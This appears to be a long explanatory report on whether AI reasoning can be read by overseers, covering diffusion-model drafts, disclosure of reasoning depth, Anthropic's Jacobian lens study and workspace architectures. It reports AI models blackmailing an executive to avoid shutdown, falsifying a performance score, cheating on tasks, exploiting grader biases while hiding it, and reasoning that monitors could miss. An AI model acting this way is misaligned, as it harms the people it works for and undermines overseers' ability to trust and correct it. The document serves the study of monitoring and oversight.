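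s = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pᵥeᵥ

where *v* is the size of the vocabulary, each *p* is the probability the model gives to one token, and each *e* is the list of numbers that stands for that token in the model. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.3, it passes on seven-tenths of the list for "cat" plus three-tenths of the list for "dog".

If nobody can read these mixtures, the longest unread path runs through every round. Engels and colleagues put its depth at 608,016 for the maximum of 48 rounds, but at only 23,571 if people can read the mixtures. The depth for Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model that Google adapted to make this one, is 21,235. These figures come from the Google DeepMind calculator, so they are not comparable with the limit of 17,000 above. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, which would cut the 608,016 figure to about a third.

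The formula makes each list a blend of tokens, so the researchers hoped to read a list by looking at the tokens with the most weight. Benchmark scores held up under the 3 percent cut-off on token probability, and also when only the eight most likely tokens were kept at each position. The researchers then sorted the remaining tokens from 800 user prompts into categories. With the 3 percent cut-off, more than 85 percent matched or resembled nearby words in the final text, even in the first rounds. With the top eight, many tokens in later rounds fitted no category. By then the model was often nearly certain of one token and the other seven looked like noise, but the researchers could not rule out that those seven carried hidden reasoning.

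They judge DiffusionGemma largely transparent, based on this evidence and on tests in which its finished text was about as useful to a monitor as Gemma 4's. The tests used answers several drafts long, and DiffusionGemma passes only finished text from one draft to the next, so the tests may have missed reasoning hidden within a single draft.

An overseer who can read every draft may still not know how the model got from one to another. Engels and colleagues asked a model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to put the answer before the reasoning. By the fourth round, the model favoured 9. It then filled in the reasoning below and changed the answer to 8, which is correct. An ordinary model cannot revise a token it has already written. In another test, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3,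 used it to work out later terms, and then replaced it. The finished text doesn't show that digit, so a monitor might sometimes need the intermediate drafts too.

Sheffield and colleagues still count DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model. The lists it passes on fail their condition on outputs, since pretraining on human text never gave a meaning to a blend of "cat" and "dog". Models such as LLaDA and Dream also revise whole drafts, but they meet the condition because they pass on only tokens. Sheffield and colleagues welcome the attempt to read the lists, but they doubt that such methods can fully replace written reasoning and expect them to work less well on larger models.

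Engels and colleagues tested a finished model, and their evidence is good reason to think that its hidden channel carries little of importance. A developer choosing a design has no such evidence yet, and could discover after an expensive training run that the channel is unreadable. The stricter rule suits that choice better, although it excludes some designs that would have turned out to be readable.

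### Disclosing depth

Korbak and colleagues want developers to publish monitorability results and use them in decisions, for example by reconsidering an architecture or, if a model's reasoning has become less readable, going back to an earlier version. But they think developers could reasonably accept a training method that greatly improved a model's conduct and made its reasoning slightly harder to monitor.

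Outsiders cannot calculate the depth of a model whose design is secret. OpenAI's chief scientist has announced that the depth of the company's leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but the public cannot independently check this. Under Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), companies would work with outside evaluators to publish verified depth figures. The evaluators could interview employees instead of seeing the designs, and employees would have a way to report false statements directly to the evaluators.

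The figures would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes that a company uses only internally. Redwood Research includes prototypes to help public understanding keep up with new designs, and because a company can more easily abandon a design with unreadable reasoning at that stage. Companies would also share other evidence on monitorability about every six months. Ideally, this would include stress tests in which evaluators prompt or train a model to carry out a forbidden side task without revealing it in its reasoning.

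Several copies of a model could exchange activations directly while adding little to the depth of the whole system, so Redwood Research wants companies to disclose how their agents communicate in addition to depth figures. Under its proposal, companies would also publish a policy on how they weigh performance against monitorability, and the rough share of their research staff and computing power devoted to designs that allow more latent reasoning. The proposal would require companies to reveal some trade secrets, and it relies on their agreement, which may be hard to get if latent reasoning makes models much more capable.

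## The case for reading the workspace a network forms by itself

Written reasoning does not show the computation a model does within a single pass through its layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents evidence that people can read part of this computation too, because Claude keeps many intermediate results in activation patterns linked to words. On this view, networks form a workspace in ordinary training because it is useful. Developers then don't have to restrict a network to named concepts to get a readable channel, though they need a good instrument to read it.

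*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains responses that Anthropic invited from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. One of the commentators, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains why training might produce such a workspace. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up basketball, Chicago and much else before it is clear which fact will be needed. Many players' names lead to "basketball", and many later parts of the network might use it, so it is efficient to represent it with one consistent pattern, much as programmers agree on a common format for data that several programs share. One possible use is to say the word, so the pattern is likely to resemble whatever makes the model say it. Nanda expects exceptions, because two parts of a network that communicate only with each other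 do not need the common format.

### How the Jacobian lens works

The researchers looked for patterns that make Claude more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. Let h(t) be the list of activations at some layer and token position *t*, and H(t′) the list in the final layer at position *t′*. A small change to one number in h(t) changes the numbers in H at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of these rates of change, with one entry for each pair of an earlier number and a final number. For each layer, the researchers averaged the tables from a thousand passages of 128 tokens:

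J = average of ∂H(t′)/∂h(t) over passages, positions *t*, and all *t′* ≥ *t*

In any one passage, a pattern may make a word more likely for reasons peculiar to that passage. Averaging removes most of these and leaves the pattern's general tendency. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J and then apply the model's own last step, in which a table W turns the final list into a score for every token:

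readout = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here norm rescales the list and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. These probabilities rank the whole vocabulary, and people read the top few words.

Suppose there are three activations, h = (3, 1, 5), and the later layers on average swap the first two. Suppose W takes the score for "ant" from the first final number and the score for "spider" from the second. The Jacobian lens multiplies h by J to get (1, 3, 5), so, ignoring the rescaling, "spider" scores 3 and "ant" scores 1. An older tool, the logit lens, applies W directly to h, as if every layer arranged its numbers the way the last one does, so it would reverse the two scores. The two lenses agree near the end of the network, but the Jacobian lens also gives sensible readings from earlier layers.

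Another tool, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's output from each layer. It does this better than the Jacobian lens, but that makes it worse at revealing the model's intermediate steps. For a question with the answer "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers, while the tuned lens showed "red" almost throughout.

### What counts as the J-space

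The lens gives every word in the vocabulary a direction at each layer, namely that word's row in the product WJ. There are more words than dimensions in the residual stream, so a sum of enough word directions could reproduce any activation at all. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of sums

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ

in which each *v* is a word's direction, no *a* is negative, and *k* is small, usually 25 or less. The J-space part of an activation is the sum of this kind that comes closest to it. This part never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variation in Claude's activations.

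The readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and in the last few layers they show the next token. In between, about 25 word directions are typically active at once. These represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because several words can belong to one idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, the readouts included only about six of the words it had read so far at any point, and only one or two at any single layer. When it read a list of 80 related words, such as animals, nearly all of them appeared in the readouts once it had read the first few, including words it had not reached yet. The J-space seems to have held the category and represented it through the words for its members.

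The J-space is also widely shared. In the middle layers, the blocks that process each token amplify word directions about ten times as much as random ones. A few attention heads specialise in copying word directions from one token position to another. To test these heads, the researchers planted a word's direction in a prompt and asked Claude whether it noticed an out-of-place thought. Claude named the planted word 54 percent of the time, but only 9 percent after they switched off the top 1 percent of these heads. Switching off the same number of other heads did not lower the rate.

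### Editing a silent step

The researchers edit the workspace by exchanging the amounts of two words in an activation:

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V contains the two word directions, *c* contains the amount of each in *h*, and σ swaps the two amounts. In the three-number example, the amounts of "spider" and "ant" are 3 and 1, so the edit turns (3, 1, 5) into (1, 3, 5).

The researchers gave Claude the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the middle layers although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", Claude answered 6. They repeated this on 50 questions that each had one unspoken step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed as predicted in 70 percent of cases for both Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of the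 experiments, and the larger Opus 4.5. It did so in 54 percent of cases for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Edits to the intermediate word, "spider", took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than edits to the answer, "eight", which suggests that Claude uses the intermediate word before it has worked out the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction partly encodes "eight", so that editing it changes the answer directly, without any reasoning.

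The researchers also tested whether the J-space merely reflects reasoning that Claude does elsewhere. They found a direction for each unspoken concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept. Only 10 to 15 percent of the variation in these directions lay in the J-space, but swapping that part changed the answer in 61 percent of 90 questions. Swapping the much larger remainder changed it in 28 percent, and in only 6 percent when the researchers held the J-space at its original values. So the small part of Claude's representation of a concept that lies in the J-space accounts for most of the representation's effect on the answer.

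A workspace should also let many processes use the same information. Anthropic reports that one edit, from "France" to "China", changed four of Claude's answers: the capital became Beijing, the language Chinese, the continent Asia and the currency the yuan. If Claude had used a separate record of the country for each type of question, a single edit could have changed at most one answer.

Results like these challenge supporters of built-in concepts, who expect edits to an ordinary network to have unpredictable effects. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps produced the predicted answer, and 101 did at double strength. The edits were much more reliable for some subjects than for others. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps between countries worked, while none between numbers did. In most failures the original word was only weakly present,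 so an overseer would have some warning that an edit might not work.

### What Claude does without it

To find out what the J-space is for, the researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at every token, except those for words Claude was about to say. Even with these removed from most of the middle layers, Claude still wrote fluently and did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging the sentiment of a text and finding answers in a passage. But its accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell almost to zero, and its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5.

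On school mathematics problems, the removal did much less damage when Claude wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once. The researchers attribute this to the text holding intermediate results that would otherwise have to stay in the J-space. If so, the J-space would matter most to overseers when a model writes little down, which fits well with the case for written reasoning.

Claude needs the J-space for some tasks but not for others, even when the tasks depend on the same fact. The edit from "Spanish" to "French" changed the language Claude named, the author it gave for the passage's language (from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo), and the old currency it gave for the country (from the peseta to the franc). But Claude still wrote in Spanish, and when the researchers inserted a French sentence into the passage, it noticed the change of language with or without the edit.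 "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in all these tasks, so an overseer who sees a word there cannot assume that the model is using it for the current task.

Information can also affect the output without appearing in the readouts. Claude broke the lines of a text at the right width while the readouts contained no numbers. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and Claude answered 46. An edit that replaced every number in the forties with one in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not change where Claude broke its lines. A habit of misbehaving could affect the output in the same way, so an overseer who relied on the readouts could miss it.

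### Looking for concealed misconduct

Anthropic's researchers tried the lens on a scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. Before Claude wrote anything, the readouts contained "leverage", "threat" and "survival", along with "fake" and "fictional". The researchers took the last two as signs that Claude had recognised a test, and removed a set of related word directions to see whether this affected its conduct. The share of its written reasoning that called the situation a test fell from 71 percent to 3 percent, and the number of runs in which it attempted blackmail rose from none in 180 to 13. In most of the other runs it still refused on ethical grounds.

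Nanda doubts that this experiment isolates silent recognition. Removing the direction for "fake" also makes Claude less likely to write the word, and what a model has written affects what it does next. Banning such words from its output might have had some of the same effect. The result still shows that Claude's good conduct depended partly on treating the scenario as a test, whether it did so silently or in writing.

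The lens also showed signs of fabrication during a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An auditor asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and the model edited the file containing the score instead. "Realistic" appeared in the readouts as it decided to make the edit, and "manipulation" appeared while it typed the false values.

Because nobody knows for certain what a model intended in cases like this, the researchers also examined models that others had deliberately trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When it received an ordinary request for code to check credit card numbers, its readouts at the first word of its reply contained "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". A normal model's readouts contained no such words. But the words also appeared in an earlier version of the cheating model, which had trained on documents about cheating but had not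 yet learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. They may partly reflect what the model had read, so they are a better reason to investigate a model than to conclude that it is misbehaving.

Another model had learned to exploit the biases of the automated graders used in training, and to hide this from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its readouts even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in the readouts of a model without the hidden aim, and neither appeared in the misbehaving model's logit lens results. Nanda was impressed because teams of researchers had needed much longer to uncover the aim, but warns that training a model for one narrow purpose can leave unusually strong traces, so real misconduct may be harder to detect.

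The researchers also gave the lens to an AI investigator that had to check 18 claims about what Claude had been representing in six transcripts. On four transcripts, it did about as well as an investigator with a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into sentences. In one of the other two, a user asked for an odd number and Claude gave an even one, because it had seen a scoring rule that rewarded even numbers. On that transcript, the investigator with the lens scored 4.5 out of 10 and the one with the autoencoder scored 10. The comparison was biased towards the autoencoder, because the answer key was based on what researchers had found using it. The lens also takes far fewer resources to build.

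### Training on reflections

If Claude reasons with representations of what it might say, changing what it would say should also change how it reasons. The researchers tested this on Haiku 4.5. They started it on 10,000 tasks, interrupted each at a random point and asked a question, such as what the most honest thing to do would be. Haiku answered using principles from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. The researchers then trained Haiku to give the same answers without the principles. They never trained it to carry out the tasks.

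They then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In one test, it had to report on an agent's search for software bugs, in which the agent had found none and made one up. The model's average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 0 is full honesty and 1 is open deception. In another test, its instructions were to deceive users, for example by exaggerating their legal risks to win business, and its score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

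Words such as "honestly" and "ethical" had become more common in the readouts. Removing them raised the scores to 0.22 and 0.23, so they account for nearly all of the improvement in the bug reports but only part of it in the other test. Nanda considers the technique promising but thinks it is weak evidence for a workspace, because other theories of how language models work could also have suggested it.

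### What a list of words leaves out

The lens can only identify concepts that are single tokens. "Blackmail" is more than one token, so in the email scenario it appeared as the fragment "black", and a reader had to guess the rest. Some readouts make no sense to people, and the researchers have not measured how often this happens.

A list of words also doesn't show how the words relate. An auditor gave Opus 4.5 invented search results reporting that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. It ignored them in its answer, and the readouts contained "fake", "fraud" and "injection". It had apparently taken the results for a prompt injection, an attempt to control a model through text that it reads. In the model trained to cheat, "fake" and "fraud" seemed to describe the model's own intentions. An overseer needs the surrounding text to tell whether a model is planning a deception or has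 spotted one.

The researchers don't claim that watching the J-space is enough to catch misconduct. They cannot predict which tasks will use it or explain how information gets into it. Their line-breaking experiment shows that a model can carry out well-practised behaviour without using it, and they warn that misconduct a model has practised often enough might not use it either.

### Nanda's replication and the other commentaries

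Nanda's team built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, using only 25 passages. When they swapped words, the model's reports changed in the expected direction, though weakly. They had moderate success making something appear in the readouts by telling the model to keep it in mind. In tasks that mixed languages, they could read and edit the intermediate concept. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the set-up or because Qwen is less capable than Claude.

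When answering a factual question required an unspoken step, editing that step had some effect, but editing the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. "France" and "Paris" may be so closely related in Qwen's activations that changing one partly changes the other, with no reasoning in between. The replication is good evidence that a different model also has a readable space of this kind, but much weaker evidence that people can redirect the model's reasoning by editing one step.

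Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that express a whole phrase. Tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared in the readouts when a sentence was ambiguous, as in the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." When the researchers pushed the activations away from these tokens, Qwen recognised puns less often and was more likely to reply with nutritional advice. Nanda calls the result preliminary, but it suggests that the lens may sometimes show what kind of processing a model is about to do as well as the facts it is using.

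Nanda accepts that Claude has a working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives partial access to it. Because the lens will probably miss important things and raise many false alarms, Nanda would use it to suggest explanations for a model's strange behaviour and use other methods to confirm them. Nanda also sees such tools as a backup for monitoring written reasoning, which will become less informative if models learn to do more in a single pass. But the tools may work less well on models trained to reason at length in activations, because those models' internal patterns could come to correspond less closely to words.

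Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, question whether the evidence shows a workspace. They accept that Claude has a set of representations that it can report and reason with. But these representations may reach the rest of the network by many unrelated routes, and so not form a single connected system. The lens selects patterns for their influence on the output, which makes it less surprising that they also have influence elsewhere. The question matters for oversight because a single system would be easier to monitor than a collection of separate ones.

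The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of global workspace theory, are more convinced. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research but list several differences from the brain. Their theory predicts specialised neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space shares its units with everything else the model computes. The brain can also keep a thought active by looping signals, but Claude has to write text and read it back.

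Dehaene and Naccache also expected information to enter a workspace all at once or not at all, and their first draft noted that nobody had shown this in Claude. The researchers then gave Claude blends of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about 38 percent of the way through the network, the activations settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as evidence of limited capacity, though they say it is unclear whether the limits resemble those of the human workspace.

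### Putting the bottleneck in the reader

Some of the lens's limits come from how it reads activations, and the researchers have tried two extensions. The first finds a direction for any word on a list of about 12,700 by averaging Claude's activations just before the word would naturally occur. With it, they could replace "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven", neither of which is a single token, and change the composer's nationality from Russian to German. This version sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. The second uses trained models to describe an activation in short phrases, and in the email scenario it produced "blackmail him by revealing". It takes much more compute because it requires two additional models.

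Predictive Concept Decoders, a design from December 2025, put the bottleneck in the tool that reads the model. An encoder compresses the model's activations into a short list of active concepts, and a decoder that sees only this list answers questions about the model in ordinary language. Developers train the two parts together to predict what the model will do, so the concepts have to be useful for prediction, and people can inspect the list to see what an answer is based on. The model itself is unchanged, so it loses no capability. But it doesn't have to compute through the listed concepts, and an overseer who edits the list changes only what the decoder reports.

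## The case that a narrow channel need not be a readable one

Concept labels give the units of a bottleneck model their meanings, and human text does the same for written reasoning and for the words in Claude's J-space. Sceptics think the labels and text make these channels readable, and that narrowness adds little. Training favours a channel that carries information useful to the receiving parts of a network. Since the sending and receiving parts learn together, any code they share will do. Making that code understandable to people takes separate work, either labelling data beforehand or deciphering the code afterwards.

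### Interchangeable codes

Suppose a network has to identify a bird as one of 200 species, and its first half can send its second half only one symbol out of 200. No narrower channel could distinguish all the species. The first half could send symbol 1 for an albatross and symbol 2 for a blackbird, or the other way round, and the second half would learn either scheme equally well. There are 200 × 199 × … × 1 possible schemes, a number with 375 digits, and all of them give the same accuracy. A reward for accuracy therefore can't favour a scheme that people would understand.

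Channels that carry lists of numbers have the same freedom. If the sender produces a list *h* and the receiver starts by multiplying it by a table of weights W, then for any reversible scrambling R

Wh = (WR⁻¹)(Rh)

If the receiver's weights change to match, it gets the same result from the scrambled list. A number that stood for wing colour in *h* could become a mixture of wing colour, beak shape and much else in *Rh*. In practice, networks learn some arrangements more easily than others, but those are not necessarily arrangements that people understand.

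The bird classifiers built by Koh and colleagues come close to a controlled test of whether narrowness alone makes a layer readable. Their ordinary network also had a layer of 112 units, as narrow as the concept layer in their bottleneck models, but it was trained only on species labels. On a score that balances missed concepts against false alarms, where 1 is perfect, probes of the ordinary network's layer scored 0.77 and the bottleneck models scored 0.92. The ordinary network's layer therefore held much of the concept information, but in a form that was harder to extract. The comparison shows how much concept labels help at a fixed width, but not whether a wider layer would have been even harder to read. Collecting those labels took a lot of work, since crowdworkers judged 312 attributes for each of 11,788 photographs, or about 3.7 million yes-or-no answers, before the researchers cut the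 list to 112.

### How much fits through the channel

One bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question, and choosing among *N* equally likely options takes log₂ *N* bits. The table shows the maximum number of bits that each of four channels could carry.

| Channel | Calculation | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| A choice among 200 species | log₂ 200 | 7.6 bits |
| 112 yes-or-no concepts | 112 × 1 | 112 bits |
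| 112 numbers of 32 bits each | 112 × 32 | 3,584 bits |
| 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 1,000 × log₂ 100,000 | about 16,600 bits |

The 112 yes-or-no units could encode the species nearly fifteen times over. Eight would be enough for an arbitrary species number, since 2⁸ is 256, leaving the other 104 to describe the bird. If those eight matched their labels half the time and the rest were perfect, the average concept error would be 3.6 percent, close to the 3 percent that the real bottleneck models scored. The average alone could not have ruled out this encoding, but Koh and colleagues also checked the concepts one by one and found each of them accurate, so the real models weren't using it.

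Many concept models pass on numbers instead of yes-or-no answers, and numbers can carry far more information. In the sequential and joint bird models, the final part received a raw score for each concept. A positive score could mean "white belly" while its exact size conveyed something else. Another joint model, which passed on probabilities instead, had a higher species error, at 22.4 percent compared with 19.9, but corrections to its concepts worked better. A probability stored in 32 bits can still carry about 30 bits of information, nearly as much as a raw score, so one could not have predicted this difference from the capacity figures.

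An upper bound on a channel's capacity guarantees only that a message needing more bits than the channel has cannot get through intact. It rules out very little when the channel has 3,584 bits available for a 7.6-bit answer. The bound also doesn't show how much of the capacity a network uses. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept values, so a layer that predicted those values perfectly would carry at most 7.6 bits, however many units it had. Ordinary English is also predictable enough that a thousand tokens of it carry far less than 16,600 bits. The unused capacity could hold a private code. Whether training puts one there is a question for experiments on leakage in concept models and on how training changes written reasoning. Even a channel with no spare capacity can use any of the interchangeable codes.

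### A workspace built for coordination

Researchers have built networks around a shared workspace for reasons that have little to do with human readers. *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, from 2021, starts from a set of specialists, each with its own list of numbers. The specialists are separate modules in some networks and positions in the input in a transformer. The workspace has a few slots, each also a list of numbers.

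At every stage of the computation, the specialists first process their own input. They then compete to write to the workspace. The network compares each slot's current contents with each specialist's state and gives every pairing a score. A softmax turns a slot's scores into shares, and the slot takes in a blend of the specialists' messages in those proportions. A stricter version lets only the few highest-scoring specialists write. Finally, the workspace broadcasts its contents. Each specialist weighs the slots by their relevance to it and adds the result to its own state:

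hₖ ← hₖ + Σⱼ sₖⱼvⱼ

Here hₖ is the state of specialist *k*, vⱼ is the message from slot *j*, and sₖⱼ is the weight the specialist gives that message.

Suppose three specialists score 2, 1 and 0 for a slot. The softmax gives them shares of 67, 24 and 9 percent. If only the top two can write, their shares become 73 and 27 percent. If their messages are (4, 0) and (0, 4), the blend is (2.9, 1.1), which the network merges with the slot's previous contents. A person looking at the slot could not tell which specialists had written to it or what the 2.9 measured.

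Exchanging information in pairs takes 10,000 comparisons for 100 specialists, while writing to and reading from eight slots takes 1,600. The researchers also expected limited capacity to make the specialists divide up the work and share only what mattered. They tested this by varying the number of slots in a network that predicts the paths of bouncing balls.

| Workspace | How well the network separated the balls (higher is better) | Prediction error (lower is better) |
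|---|---|---|
| None; specialists communicate in pairs | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 slots | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 slots | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 slots | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 slots | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 slots | 0.351 | 0.080 |

Five slots worked best, ten were only slightly better than no workspace, and two were worse. The gains varied on other tasks. Transformers with a workspace learned faster than ordinary ones to recognise equilateral triangles and to answer questions about coloured shapes. They tracked a hidden object through a video correctly 71.3 percent of the time, compared with 70.8 percent for ordinary ones, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. In a test on 36 pairs of Atari games, a modular network with a workspace typically scored 13 percent higher on the first game and 11 percent higher on the second.

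One result did concern interpretability. The researchers trained a network to generate rows of handwritten digits pixel by pixel. Without a workspace, a single specialist was active for every pixel. Adding a workspace led one specialist to handle the digits and two others to handle different parts of the background. This made it easier to see which specialist was doing what, but it didn't show what they communicated. The researchers wanted the specialists to develop a common language, and having one improved performance, but nobody labelled the slots or trained them to match human concepts.

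### What later workspaces carried

Later designs have mostly kept the same aims. In *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace*, Devillers, Maytié and VanRullen (2023) connected an image network and a text network through a shared list of numbers. The system learned to translate between pictures and descriptions with a seventh to a quarter of the matched examples that full supervision needed. They judged this shared workspace by how well it supported translation, search and classification.

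In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) built small agents with a four-slot workspace. Measures of the agents' access to information collapsed when all four slots were removed, but fell much less when only some were. However, the workspace's broadcast also amplified noise inside the agents and made them fragile.

A workspace may not carry the kind of message its designers intended. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, studied small language models in which one module has information on who holds each object and another has information on where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the first module can send the holder's name, which the second uses to look up the location. If the first module also has access to people's locations, it can work out the answer itself and send that instead. In both cases, the system answers correctly and fails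 when the researchers cut the channel.

He and Wu distinguish these cases by swapping messages. In one input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In another, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. They run the model on the first input but replace the first module's message with the one it produced for the second input. If the second module ignores the message, the answer is "room". If it merely passes on a finished answer, the answer is "kitchen". If it receives Bill's name and looks up where he is, the answer is "hospital".

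Their four main models, in which neither module had all the facts, gave the "hospital" type of answer in 97 percent of 2,048 cases. He and Wu then trained two models with the same design on different data, giving the sending module access to both sets of facts. One passed on finished answers in 511 of 512 cases, while the other looked them up in all 512. In a workspace model where a single module could read everything, the broadcast was almost unused, and 2,017 of 2,048 answers were still correct with it switched off.

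These experiments support the sceptics' case in one respect, because even people who knew the wiring in full could not deduce from it what the messages meant. They also show that researchers can discover the meaning afterwards. But the case He and Wu studied was unusually easy. It had four objects, four people and four places, so they could work out in advance what each possible use of a message would produce.

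### Goyal and Bengio's contrary expectation

Anirudh Goyal and Yoshua Bengio, who both worked on the 2021 workspace, expected such a bottleneck to favour contents that people can put into words. Their argument in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) rests on inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning system prefer some solutions over others that fit its data equally well. In the argument from interchangeable codes, accuracy is the only basis for preferring one solution over another, but a workspace might add others.

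Goyal and Bengio argue that a module must be able to use a message no matter which module sent it. A warning of fire may come from smell or from sight, so the two senders need a common way to represent fire that is tied to neither sense. The workspace also holds only a few items at a time, which is useful only if a few items are enough to predict something. The sentence "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground" mentions very few things and makes a strong prediction, whereas three pixels rarely determine a fourth. Having to reason with only a few variables at once therefore favors variables of the kind that words describe. Goyal and Bengio also point out that people usually report their conscious thoughts in language, and they expect a simple but lossy translation from the contents of a workspace into words.

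This argument is a good reply to part of the sceptical case. If every number in a message mixed together many concepts, a receiver would need most of the numbers to recover any one concept, and a system that could handle only a few numbers at a time would struggle. But the argument doesn't establish which symbol stands for which concept. A network could represent fire cleanly as symbol 17, and someone would still have to notice that symbol 17 appears when there is a fire. That takes work, though much less than unscrambling a mixture.

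Goyal and Bengio don't rely on the bottleneck alone either. They recommend training systems on language together with the observations and actions it describes, so that the workspace comes to represent the kinds of things people talk about, without having to match a fixed list of labels. They also think that much knowledge can't be put into words, and that neighbouring modules can communicate directly rather than through the workspace. So even on their view, an overseer who could read the workspace perfectly would miss part of the computation.

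### Evidence from discrete codes

The best support comes from work on discrete messages. In *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021) cut each message between the parts of a network into segments and replaced every segment with the nearest entry in a shared codebook. With 15 segments and 30 entries, a message can carry at most 15 × log₂ 30, or about 74 bits. They also proved an upper bound on how much average results can differ between training examples and new examples of the same kind. The bound's main term is *G* ln *L* for *G* segments and *L* entries, or about 51 here. The corresponding term for a continuous message of 100,000 numbers, with 10,000 training examples, is about 1.2 million.

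The codebook helped in practice too. With eight segments, a transformer's accuracy rose from 76 to 88 percent on questions about the relation between two shapes, and from 57 to 63 percent on questions about three shapes. Networks with the codebook were also better at predicting movement under unfamiliar conditions in all eight Atari games tested, though in three the difference could have been chance. *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization* (2022) reports further gains from adjusting the tightness of the bottleneck to each input.

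But the researchers designed these messages to be discrete, so the results show that discrete messages are useful, not that a narrow channel produces them. The codebook entries are also unnamed. Each is a list of numbers that the network learns along with its other parameters.

Experiments with agents that invent their own symbols test readability more directly. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017), two agents exchanged symbols to complete a task. With most of the codes they invented, the agents scored nearly perfectly, but people could not interpret the codes. The codes became more like human language as the researchers tightened the rules on communication, so the right restrictions can help. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) reports that deciphering such codes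 still takes a lot of manual analysis.

Requiring a readable code can reduce performance. *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026) reports that agents with a code designed by people were about 50 percent less efficient than agents that had developed their own. A probe could identify an agent's situation from the invented symbols 58 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing and 100 percent for the designed code. However, in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) found that agents trained to describe their observations in human language as well as to act did better than agents with invented codes across various tasks, and worked better with new partners. The descriptions gave these agents extra information to learn from, which may explain part of the advantage.

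So readability does not always reduce performance, but in that experiment the readability came from training on human language. The same is true of Claude, whose word-linked workspace fits Goyal and Bengio's expectation but formed in a model that had learned to predict human text. A fairer test of the bottleneck's contribution would be to train a network without language or concept labels and check whether the contents of its workspace translate easily into words.

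## What blackboard systems showed about inspection and control

The builders of early blackboard systems decided in advance what each entry in the shared workspace would mean, so they never had to decipher a learned code. Researchers have built such systems since the 1970s, so we have decades of practical evidence on whether an explicit shared workspace makes a program easier to follow and steer.

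*The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* (Nii, 1986) counts Hearsay-II, a program that answered spoken questions, as the first blackboard system. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed it in a speech programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded from 1971 to 1976. The university also produced Harpy, which did the same task without a blackboard.

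### How Hearsay-II worked

People asked Hearsay-II spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts, using a 1,011-word vocabulary and a restricted grammar. Speech is ambiguous at every scale. A listener who can't distinguish "till" from "tell" or "rings" from "brings" has four possible versions of "tell Bob rings". *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) describes how the program kept such alternatives open until other evidence ruled them out.

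The blackboard had several levels. The lowest held measurements of the sound, and the levels above it held, in order, segments of sound, syllables, words, sequences of words, and phrases. Each entry was a hypothesis about one stretch of the recording, such as "the word 'any', from 0.24 to 0.49 seconds, credibility 65 out of 100", and was linked to the entries that supported it. The blackboard could hold rival hypotheses about the same stretch at the same time.

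Separate modules, called knowledge sources, wrote these entries. Each had a condition and an action. One module's condition was the appearance of a new syllable, and its action was to look up words containing that syllable and post the likely ones. The module that posted the syllable did not call the word module and needed no information about it.

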